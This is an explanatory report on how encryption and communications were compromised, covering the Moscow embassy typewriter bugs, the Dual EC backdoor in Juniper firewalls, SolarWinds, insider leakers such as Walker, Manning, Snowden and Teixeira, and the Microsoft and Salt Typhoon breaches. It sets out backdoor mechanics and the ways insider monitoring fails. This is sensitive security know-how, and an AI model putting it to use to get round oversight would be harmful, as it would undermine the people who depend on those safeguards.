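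President Reagan approved a plan to replace almost everything in the Moscow embassy that plugged into a wall socket. NSA shipped in about 10 tons of equipment and took about 11 tons home. To protect the replacements, its staff used special plastic bags, staples with microscopic markings and sensors that recorded whenever the trailer doors were opened. They could find only 50 of the 250 typewriters they needed, so those went to the most sensitive offices.

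About 25 people then searched the old equipment, comparing X-rays of each item with images of clean examples. Many expected to find a bug in the cipher machines. An engineering technician working alone one evening noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine, and found the implant. He later said he was lucky and could easily have missed it after so many X-rays.

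Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. The State Department destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI couldn't establish who had used the 16 typewriters or for what.

### Dual EC and the Juniper firewalls

A sabotaged random-number generator can expose the keys of a sound cipher. Most generators calculate a long series of random-looking numbers from a secret internal value called the state. A device sends some of these numbers over the network unencrypted, for instance to mark the start of a new connection, and uses others to make secret keys. An eavesdropper who can work out the state from the unencrypted numbers can also calculate the keys and read the traffic.

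In 2006 NIST published a generator called Dual EC, which came from NSA. It relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but reversing the multiplication is infeasible. If the current state is s, the generator outputs most of s × Q and derives its next state from s × P. Now suppose that whoever chose the points kept a secret number d for which P = d × Q. Then:

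d × (s × Q) = s × P

Anyone who holds d can use an output to compute the generator's next state. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the holder has to try up to 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Without d, finding the next state requires solving a hard elliptic-curve problem.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in 2007. They didn't accuse NSA of keeping such a number, and nobody outside the agency could check, because the points look the same whether or not it did. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and later withdrew it.

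The American company Juniper used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations relied on to encrypt connections between their offices. Juniper had chosen its own Q and said that it passed the output through a second generator, which should have made any weakness in the first harmless. On 17 December 2015, it announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in the firewalls' software. One change gave an intruder administrative access, and the other could let someone decrypt the traffic.

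*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive versions of the software and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one in 2012. The second generator should still have protected customers, but a programming error had kept it from ever running. The researchers put their own Q into a firewall in the laboratory and confirmed that a passive eavesdropper who knew the matching secret could decrypt its connections.

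The intruders exploited an existing weakness in the encryption by changing one constant, which gave them the advantage that Dual EC offered to whoever chose the points. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon, a customer, insisted on it, and that the company's investigators attributed the tampering to a Chinese state group. If both claims are right, a feature that American officials asked for helped a rival state attack an American product. The altered constant remained in place for about three years. There is no public count of the organisations whose traffic the intruders read.

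### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, entered US agencies through a routine software update, which administrators are supposed to install promptly. The update came from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders can hide unusually well in such software because it has wide access and normally communicates with many other machines.

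The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the incident in January 2022. It reported that the intruders had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. They later inserted malicious code while the company's systems were assembling the finished program, after the developers had written it and before SolarWinds signed it. A digital signature lets a customer check that a file comes from the holder of the supplier's signing key and that nobody has altered it since. These updates passed that check, because SolarWinds really had signed them. (A signature is no more reliable if an attacker has the key, as when Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023.)

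Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to SolarWinds' estimate. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about 0.6% of the customers who received the code:

(9 + 100) / 18,000 ≈ 0.006

The SVR presumably chose these targets for their value. It had reason to leave the rest alone, because each further intrusion took skilled labour and increased the risk of discovery. Automation would mainly reduce the labour needed, so an agency can't count on being too unimportant for a follow-up intrusion.

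The known damage was mostly in unclassified government systems. The Justice Department said the intruders might have accessed about 3% of its Microsoft email accounts, and that it had no indication that classified systems were affected. If the same update had been installed on an air-gapped network, it would have put hostile code on the protected side, as the 2008 worm did, but the code would have had no internet connection to its operators.

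FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, uncovered the operation after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for an employee's login. They traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye and SolarWinds disclosed the compromise on 13 December 2020, about nine months after the first malicious updates went out. That night the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected software.

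CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, later told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the malicious code. He added that this wasn't practical for every agency.

A supplier can also expose messages when an intruder breaches its servers without tampering with its product. TeleMessage sold US officials a modified version of Signal that kept copies of their messages for official records. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but these copies were outside that protection. In May 2025 a hacker took data from the company's servers, including readable message fragments. Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the material, including diplomatic staff and at least one White House employee. TeleMessage was a commercial service, not an accredited channel for classified information. Public reporting from 2025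 and 2026 contains no confirmed supplier compromise of an accredited military or diplomatic cipher system, but that is weak reassurance because Crypto AG's secret lasted for decades.

### What inspection could have caught

Inspection works best when the inspector has an uncompromised version to compare with. NSA found the typewriter implants that way, and a thorough X-ray in 1978 could probably have found the early ones. The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls was also visible to anyone who compared the software from before and after the change. Outside researchers identified it within days of Juniper's announcement, but nobody seems to have had a reason to look in the previous three years.

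Comparing one machine with another would not have exposed the weakness in Crypto AG's equipment, because it was in the design and every machine of the same version had it. To find it, a customer needed codebreakers who could attack the algorithm. Yugoslavia and Argentina had people good enough to find flaws, but they then depended on the supplier to fix them. They would have needed to repeat the analysis on every replacement or design their own.

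Dual EC is even harder to check. Examining P and Q can't show whether somebody kept the secret number, short of a breakthrough on the underlying mathematical problem. A buyer can only ask the designers to prove that they chose the points in a way that prevented anyone from knowing the number, and refuse the product if they can't. AI systems that search suppliers' code for flaws could greatly reduce the work of comparing software, but they don't remove this limit.

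Reading the SolarWinds developers' source code would not have exposed the intrusion, because the intruders added their own code later. An independent team could have detected the addition by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing the result with the signed update. This only works if the supplier shares its source and the build gives identical results each time, which is often not the case for commercial software. For most customers, monitoring the server's outgoing traffic was a more realistic check.

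Of the four suppliers or customers, only Juniper found the compromise through its own review. A foreign ally warned the United States about the implants, another victim exposed the SolarWinds compromise, and leaked internal histories settled the Crypto AG case. A government that relies on its own inspections should probably expect to miss compromises for years.

### The argument for national suppliers

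The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded from the Crypto AG affair that the Swiss government should buy no encryption from foreign suppliers. It reasoned that officials have almost no influence over whether a foreign company is trustworthy. A company that develops and manufactures in Switzerland can let officials test its devices and even help design them. The delegation also wanted suppliers to be demonstrably Swiss-owned.

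Switzerland's experience supports this to some extent. Crypto AG sold weak machines around the world, but every review the delegation learned of found that those it sold to the Swiss authorities were sound. Swiss specialists had found and fixed weaknesses in several types of device, helped by knowledge from the intelligence service. Iraq is a cruder example. According to Crypto Museum, Crypto AG lost most of its business there once Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. That protected Iraq from this supplier, but it doesn't show that the Iraqi machines were sound.

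Domestic suppliers can also be compromised. Crypto AG was a Swiss company whose reputation for neutrality attracted the CIA and the BND, and the Swiss police failed to discover who owned it. The delegation also found that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. American agencies were likewise buying from domestic suppliers when SolarWinds and Juniper products were compromised, and Dual EC was a US national standard. A supplier's nationality affects which government can put legal pressure on it, but a foreign service can still break into its network or recruit its staff.

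A supplier's nationality is also hard to define for services. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised them, but often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft stopped the practice for Pentagon systems within days. ProPublica didn't establish that anyone had abused the arrangement, but the case shows that a department can buy from a domestic company and still depend on people it would never have cleared.

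Small countries also struggle to sustain a domestic encryption industry because they have few customers for it. Switzerland's industry depended partly on exports. When the government put off decisions on export licences for Crypto AG's successor firms in June 2020, the defence ministry couldn't say how the army would be affected if one of them went bankrupt. Two military communications projects worth 2.2 billion francs relied on secure encryption.

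The delegation's evidence supports national expertise more than national ownership. Swiss machines were sound because the government had people who could examine them and a supplier that had to listen to them. The delegation recognised this and recommended that the army keep enough cryptographic skill to judge whatever the government buys. It observed that the skill needed to check a device is inseparable from the skill needed to break one. Few governments have much of it, and those that do also have an interest in keeping other countries' equipment weak. Switzerland's intelligence service had both the knowledge and the interest, and for 26 years it didn't tell the country's defence ministers what it knew about Crypto AG.

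## Case histories of insiders who passed on keys and messages

Even a sound machine from a trustworthy supplier depends on the people who use it. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but someone at each end has to hold the key and read the text. A disloyal clerk can photocopy either one, bypassing a good cipher that would take an outsider trillions of years to break.

The damage depends on what the insider takes. A stolen key exposes more than a stolen message because it exposes everything encrypted with it, including messages the thief never saw. John Walker sold keys, while Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira took documents from networks that let them reach far more than their jobs required.

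### John Walker and the Navy's keys

Walker was a US Navy radioman who rose to warrant officer and ran the radio room of a nuclear missile submarine. In October 1967, short of money after opening a bar, he photocopied the next month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters and took the copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that the KGB could tell the document was genuine by comparing it with NSA papers from another spy.

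The most important machine was the KW-7, which US forces used widely for teleprinter messages. To read KW-7 traffic, the Soviet Union needed a recording of the radio signal, a working machine, and the sender's key for that day. Anyone within range could record the signal. Walker supplied the keys, which were printed lists and cards that operators used to set up the machine.

The Soviets' KW-7 probably came from the USS *Pueblo*, a spy ship that North Korea captured in January 1968. Within two days, an aircraft left North Korea for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. According to an internal NSA history in the National Archives, there is no direct evidence that the Soviets got the *Pueblo*'s KW-7, but there is ample indirect evidence.

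NSA's final damage assessment (1969) put the threat to future communications from the loss of the machines at zero, because American designers had assumed that an enemy would learn how their machines worked. Units stopped using the captured keys the day after the capture, and NSA had replaced all the reserve keys by 1 March. But the assessment also warned that knowledge of the machines would greatly help anyone who obtained keys through espionage and had recorded the traffic with accurate timing. When NSA's deputy director signed the assessment in July 1969, Walker had been selling keys for 21 months.

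The armed services had always assumed that captured machines were useless without the key lists, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They were right about the cipher, but the Navy's secrets therefore depended on the honesty of everyone who handled a list. NSA kept the KW-7 in service with modifications, and Walker sold the Soviets the manual describing them, according to Station HYPO, a site on the history of naval codebreaking.

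Many of the keys Walker sold had already expired. The custodian of an expired key had 72 hours to destroy it, and Walker copied it first. Months later he left the copies at a "dead drop", a hiding place where a spy and a handler can exchange packages without meeting. The Soviets could then decrypt traffic they had recorded while the key was in use, a method known as "store now, decrypt later". People guarded expired keys less carefully because the keys no longer protected new messages, even though they still protected all the messages already encrypted with them.

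Laura Heath, a US Army major, asked in a 2005 master's thesis how one sailor, John Walker, could defeat the system that sent operational orders to the fleet. In her abstract, reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), she argues that far too many people had access to the keys and that background investigations were cursory and often late. Walker had forged papers to show that the Navy had renewed his clearance. Heath also concluded that the Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying "even in theory". Audits count the original key cards, which remain in place after someone photographs them.

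Former Navy operators disputed some of Heath's technical details in comments on an earlier post by Schneier (2005). They said the fleet broadcast used the KW-37, not the KW-7, which carried two-way traffic. NSA's history confirms the point about the KW-37. But Walker sold keys for both machines, so the mistake doesn't weaken Heath's argument about how the Navy handled keys.

### How much the Soviets read

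A month after the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, the head of the Navy said it had the problem "bounded". In July a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. In *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Smith (1997) thinks the number exposed was much higher. But in 1994 a Russian who said he had led the deciphering told American intelligence that he had only 25 people and that daily output was low.

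A million messages over 17 years is about 160 a day:

1,000,000 / (17 × 365) ≈ 161

That would be six or seven a day for each of 25 people, so the two accounts may be closer than they look. They do conflict on staffing, since Yurchenko said thousands of people worked on the material. Yurchenko also had limited knowledge of the case, because the KGB told him about it only so he could investigate how the Americans caught Walker.

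Most of the messages were probably months old when the Soviets read them. Smith therefore doubts that they had much tactical value, and thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned from them about its own weaknesses and future American weapons. The U.S. Navy's signals-intelligence units used separate keys, and nobody in Walker's ring had clearance for that work, so the Soviets probably couldn't read those units' messages. The rest of the fleet had only two basic KW-7 networks, the Atlantic and the Pacific, so each stolen key could expose a great deal of traffic.

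Some American officers noticed that Soviet ships kept appearing at the right place and time to watch US exercises, and from the early 1970s the naval intelligence analyst Rich Haver privately wondered whether US communications were secure. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or visible supply patterns, much as the Germans had when they investigated Enigma. Replacing the cipher machines worldwide would have been enormously expensive, and it wouldn't have stopped the leak, because Walker and his partner Jerry Whitworth would have received the new keys too.

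The KGB left little evidence for investigators to find. It limited Walker to about two deliveries a year at first, refused when he later offered more, and let only about three people at the Soviet embassy in Washington know about him. Solomatin, the KGB station chief who recruited him, later said little of the material went to North Vietnam because the KGB wanted to protect its source. But Oleg Kalugin, another KGB officer, said the North Vietnamese did benefit from it.

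NSA had made a good estimate of the threat. It learned that the KGB had created a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with twenty officers working on North Americans, and an internal study concluded that keys were highly vulnerable. Yet neither NSA nor the Navy's controls caught Walker, who spied for more than 17 years. His ex-wife reported him in November 1984. The FBI agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and marked the report as needing no follow-up. A supervisor happened to find it a month later in a routine check of inactive files.

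### Two-person control and electronic keys

The Walker case led to a 1988 decision to emphasise two-person control, under which nobody can handle keys alone. A retired Navy cryptologist, commenting on Schneier's 2005 post, described a safe inside another safe, with the two combinations held by different groups. He called the arrangement a scheduling nightmare.

Some invented numbers show why the Navy thought the trouble worthwhile. Suppose there are 1,000 custodians, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to sell keys. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one leak is:

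1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If custodians work in 500 random pairs and a theft needs both members, the chance of a theft falls to about 0.05%. But it rises to about 10% if a willing custodian can persuade the other member one time in ten.

Walker was persuasive, but he was choosing among friends and relatives. He recruited his friend Whitworth, his brother Arthur and his son Michael, and is known to have failed only with his daughter Laura. A navy can make such collusion harder by pairing people who don't know each other well and changing the pairs often.

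The case also sped up the move to electronic keys. These leave no printed key card for a clerk to photograph, and fewer people need to handle a key that travels encrypted from the issuing system to the machine. NSA hastened the introduction of a newer cipher machine that could take such keys, and the Navy divided its traffic among more networks so that any one key exposed less of it. The Pentagon also founded PERSEREC, a centre for research on personnel security.

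### Chelsea Manning and the shared network

After the attacks of September 2001, investigators found that US agencies had failed to combine what they knew, and Congress and the White House pressed them to share more. One result was a Pentagon-led programme, launched in 2003, that put diplomatic reporting on SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, where soldiers could search it. Charlie Wisecarver, the State Department's former chief technology officer, described the programme in testimony reported by Courthouse News.

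Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate in *Joint Statement for the Record* that SIPRNet connected about 2,000 military locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users. All of them needed a Secret clearance, but much of the data had little or no access control beyond that. The software did not check whether a cleared user needed a particular cable.

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst stationed near Baghdad, copied about 251,000 cables in 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) reports that the State Department had put "some 250,000" cables in the shared database and sent 2.4 million by other systems. Manning therefore seems to have taken nearly everything in the database but only a small part of the department's total traffic. SIPRNet's encryption presumably worked throughout,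 since the network was meant to deliver readable cables to users like Manning.

Ordinary security controls failed. Manning's computer could write files to a compact disc, and the database had no way to detect unauthorised downloading, according to Federal News Network's *State database flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaksd* (2011). Senator Susan Collins complained that her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost instantly, while the military had missed more than 250,000 downloads in under two months. The authorities learned of Manning from Adrian Lamo, a hacker, after Manning described the leak to him online.

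Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011) quotes Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, admitting that "We took a risk" to give military forces quick access to data. The question was how much of that access to withdraw. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), Senator Joseph Lieberman warned against returning to the habits that preceded the 2001 attacks.

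The State Department cut the link between SIPRNet and its cable database but kept sending cables to more than 65 agencies by other routes. The Pentagon disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet computers. The exceptions had strict controls, such as designated machines that required two people. The Pentagon also began issuing 500,000 smart cards so that systems could reliably identify each user and record what they opened.

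Smart cards also let a system limit access by role, but Takai and Ferguson warned that this would work much better for some jobs than for others. A system can keep a financial analyst away from intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst still needs enormous amounts of data. Strict limits might have kept Manning, an intelligence analyst in Baghdad, from reading cables about distant countries, at the risk of hiding a connection that nobody had anticipated. An alarm on bulk copying would probably have done more good with fewer drawbacks, because few analysts need to copy a whole database.

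### Edward Snowden and the administrator's account

Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii through private contractors, for part of that time as a system administrator. Administrators fix accounts, move files and keep servers running, so their own accounts often give them access to documents they have no need to read. Some AI agents now have similarly broad access. Two-person control over keys did not stop Snowden, because his ordinary duties included moving data.

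The House intelligence committee concluded in a 2016 review that Snowden had taken more than 1.5 million documents, and that he began copying them in bulk in 2012 with automated tools. Snowden disputes much of the committee's account. The figure is an estimate of what he copied, and it's unclear how much he gave to journalists. Newspapers began publishing stories based on the material in June 2013.

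American officials had hoped that monitoring would discourage people like Manning. Two Pentagon officials wrote that "simply understanding that we have this monitoring capability creates deterrence" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Knowing about the monitoring can deter someone like Walker, who wanted to keep his income and stay out of prison, but it was never likely to deter Snowden, who fled abroad and publicly identified himself within days of the first stories.

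NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by 90%. The Pentagon's inspector general examined seven of the agency's new security measures and reported in 2016 that NSA had not fully carried out three of them. The agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to transfer data, and its technology for overseeing privileged users was incomplete.

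In August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades. The NSA, which sets the cryptographic rules for national security systems, had failed to detect him for most of his career and was still struggling to limit privileged access three years after Edward Snowden's leaks.

### Jack Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

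Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job gave him access to a Top Secret network, though he wasn't an analyst. From 2022 he shared classified intelligence on the chat service Discord. He first typed out what he had read and later posted photographs of printed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, a week after newspapers reported that the documents were circulating online.

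Teixeira kept his access throughout, even though people around him had seen warning signs. In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket. Supervisors told him to stop taking notes, and the next month they told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 someone again saw him looking at material unrelated to his work.

The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that there was no evidence Teixeira's supervisors knew he was publishing secrets. But several people in the unit knew of his suspicious behaviour, and a few who knew more deliberately didn't report all of it to security officials, some because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

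The unit had made the rule hard for these colleagues to apply. Its leaders had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general criticised this because it exposed staff to more intelligence than they needed and blurred the meaning of need to know. A colleague who saw Teixeira reading intelligence could reasonably have thought the unit wanted him to. The inspector general also found that night-shift staff sometimes spent hours alone and that nobody monitored what they printed.

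In July 2023 Pentagon leaders shifted back towards containment. They ordered tighter accounting for Top Secret material, better detection of electronic devices in secure rooms, and a new office to oversee the monitoring of users, but kept the policy of sharing intelligence widely with those who need it. Very tight limits also create a security risk, because officials who can't get information through the classified system may turn to private messaging apps.

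### What monitoring has caught

In October 2011, after the Manning leak, President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme. Standards issued in 2012 require agencies to monitor what users do on those networks. Monitoring can identify a culprit quickly once an agency knows of a leak. In 2017 a news outlet showed the government a leaked NSA report, and records showed that six people had printed it. The FBI arrested one of them, Reality Winner, within days.

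In October 2024, CIA analyst Asif Rahman printed and photographed documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and they appeared on Telegram the next day. The FBI arrested him the following month, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. The FBI caught Rahman much sooner than Walker, who spied for 17 years, but Rahman's documents appeared in public, which alerted the CIA to the leak.

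Spies who deal privately with a foreign service tend to go undetected for longer. Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the USS *Essex*, sold ship manuals and other information to a Chinese intelligence officer for about 18 months before his arrest in 2023. A jury convicted him in August 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison. Michael Schena, a State Department employee, used a phone to photograph Secret documents on his office screen for people he believed worked for China. Software that counts downloads and print jobs can't detect such photographs. Schena received a four-year sentence in 2025.

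In May 2025 prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, with trying to give secrets to a friendly foreign government. They alleged that he had copied classified information onto notepaper by hand and carried it out. The FBI began investigating after a tip about his offer to that government. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a system administrator in Maryland who worked for a contractor, with taking classified reports home. The FBI's affidavit used computer records to reconstruct how he had copied and printed a report the previous October, but the records hadn't prevented the alleged removal.

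Monitoring every user also produces false alarms. If software watches 500,000 people and wrongly flags one in a thousand each month, investigators would have to check 500 innocent people every month, perhaps to find one spy. They can raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, but the software may then miss a patient insider who takes a few pages at a time.

Prosecutions can't show what fraction of disloyal insiders the government catches, and nobody can count the people whom monitoring deterred. The evidence on keys is somewhat more encouraging, because no US prosecution made public since the Walker ring has involved the sale of cryptographic keys on a similar scale. Two-person control and electronic distribution may have worked, or a better-hidden spy may still be selling keys on that scale, although he would need access that far fewer people now have.

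## Official inquiries into breaches of email, telephone and messaging services

Manning and Teixeira took secrets from networks the government had built to hold them. But much sensitive government business goes through ordinary email, commercial phone lines and messaging apps. Several official inquiries have examined breaches of these services since 2023. The inquiries had very different powers, and one of the most important ended before it could report.

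### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes the board as a partnership of government and industry experts that independently investigates major incidents and recommends changes. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated fully.

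When someone logs in to cloud email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again, so anyone who has the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It shouldn't have worked on government mailboxes, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens allowed it to. The group could therefore open essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

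Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for old keys that were still active. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

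The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They read the mail of Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. At a minute per email, one person would need 1,000 hours to read them all, or about six months of full-time work. A language model can do a first sort much faster, so a department can no longer count on its secrets going unnoticed among routine messages.

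The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when somebody accessed mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence.

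The Cyber Safety Review Board could not establish how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had used a quantum computer or that an insider had stolen the key during its creation, and still had no answer nine months later. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It is also unknown whether the group took other keys. The break-in may have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft published, because Microsoft based that date on logs that went back only 30 days.

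### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

In 2024 it emerged that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine large US telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the intruders targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*. A 1994 law requires American carriers to build wiretap capability into their networks. A list of wiretap targets can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has found.

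The Cyber Safety Review Board began examining the intrusions into telephone carriers in late 2024. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, and the review stopped. The public therefore never got an independent account of which carriers' mistakes let the intruders in or how many officials' calls they heard.

The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from the United States and its allies, is the fullest official document on the campaign. It draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025, according to CISA (2025). The agencies behind it have criminal and intelligence powers that the board never had, but the advisory is a technical guide to help network operators find and remove the intruders, so it doesn't assess the carriers'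 conduct. The agencies also linked the activity to three Chinese companies that, according to the NSA, supply China's military and Ministry of State Security. The FBI counted more than 200 American companies among the targets of the campaign, which reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025).

In June 2022, CISA received a report it had commissioned, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the telephone networks. It kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the breaches. His claim is hard to establish. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old signalling system that phone networks use to connect calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon did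 not get in through SS7, though one said the group used it for some early reconnaissance. Mandatory standards might still have closed the routes the group did use.

T-Mobile largely escaped. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity before four of them went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). So at least one carrier was able to detect the group in time.

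A later House inquiry, which unlike the board could subpoena witnesses and records, examined how Chinese companies remained connected to American networks. According to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026), the bipartisan report found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States after regulators had pushed them out. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners know nothing about it, so the route alone doesn't prove that the carrier helped.

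### The FBI and other federal agencies

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating suspicious activity on an unclassified network that it uses to manage court-authorised surveillance. CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident* quotes an FBI statement saying that the intruders entered through a third party. Press reports identify the third party as a commercial internet provider, which would make this a supply-chain compromise.

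On 23 March the FBI classed the breach as a "major incident", a legal category that obliges an agency to notify Congress. The law does not require an independent investigation, and the FBI and the Justice Department examined the breach themselves. The FBI told Congress that the system held records of calls to and from monitored phones and personal details of people under investigation. IBTimes UK reported in early April that nobody had confirmed that any call content was stolen, and that the government had not formally attributed the attack. Investigators suspected hackers linked to the Chinese government. The methods resembled Salt Typhoon's, but that is fairly weak evidence of who was responsible, because other groups can also attack through a supplier.

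In August 2026 the US government blamed a private Chinese company for a series of intrusions into all three branches of government. According to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026), the FBI said the hackers disguised their activity as ordinary network traffic and sold what they stole to Chinese intelligence services. The victims included the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA. Beijing denies engaging in hacking. A company that sells stolen information can break in before it has a buyer, so an office that no intelligence service has asked about may still be worth attacking.

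### What call records reveal

The records stolen from the FBI were metadata, as was much of what Salt Typhoon collected, and encryption doesn't hide metadata. If a foreign intelligence service sees from such records that the FBI is recording the numbers one of its spies calls, it knows the spy is under suspicion and can withdraw him.

Location is especially hard to hide. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. An invented example shows why so few are needed. Suppose a city has a million phones, and an official carries a second phone that isn't registered in her name. An analyst knows four places she visited, and at each of those times about 1% of the city's phones were in the same area. If people moved around independently, the number of unrelated phones that matched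 all four by chance would be:

1,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.01

Any phone that does match is therefore probably hers. Real movements aren't independent, since colleagues travel between the same buildings. The analyst would need more sightings to tell her phone from theirs, but a carrier's records contain thousands.

Salt Typhoon's campaign also covered transport and hotel companies. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warned that the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence identify and track its targets' communications and movements around the world. Combining call records with hotel and travel data used to take teams of analysts, but software does this kind of repetitive work well.

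### The Signal chat and TeleMessage

After the Salt Typhoon breaches, CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets in December 2024 to replace ordinary calls and texts with end-to-end encrypted apps such as Signal, which prevent a carrier from reading messages. Pentagon rules still barred staff from using such apps for nonpublic information, with narrow exceptions.

On 15 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the timing of US strikes in Yemen to a Signal group with 19 members, one of them a journalist. The DoD Inspector General compared his message with an email marked Secret that US Central Command had sent over SIPRNet about 15 hours earlier. Both gave the same aircraft and times and contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security).

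Hegseth wrote that the details were unclassified or safe for him to declassify. The inspector general agreed that he had the authority to decide this, but found that he had broken Pentagon rules by sending nonpublic information from a personal phone over an unapproved app. He and his office had also failed to keep the messages as official records. The inspector general concluded that the message put the mission and American pilots at risk, because the Houthis could have moved their people or prepared for the attack if they had seen it.

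An inspector general can request a department's records and question its staff under oath, but Hegseth declined an interview and wouldn't hand over his phone. Signal had already deleted some messages automatically. The Pentagon had a fuller transcript from the White House but refused to share it, so the investigators relied on the version The Atlantic had published. They couldn't investigate the national security adviser, who had invited the journalist, because they had no authority over the White House. One official said that Hegseth had posted the same strike details in a second Signal group, but the investigators couldn't verify this without his phone.

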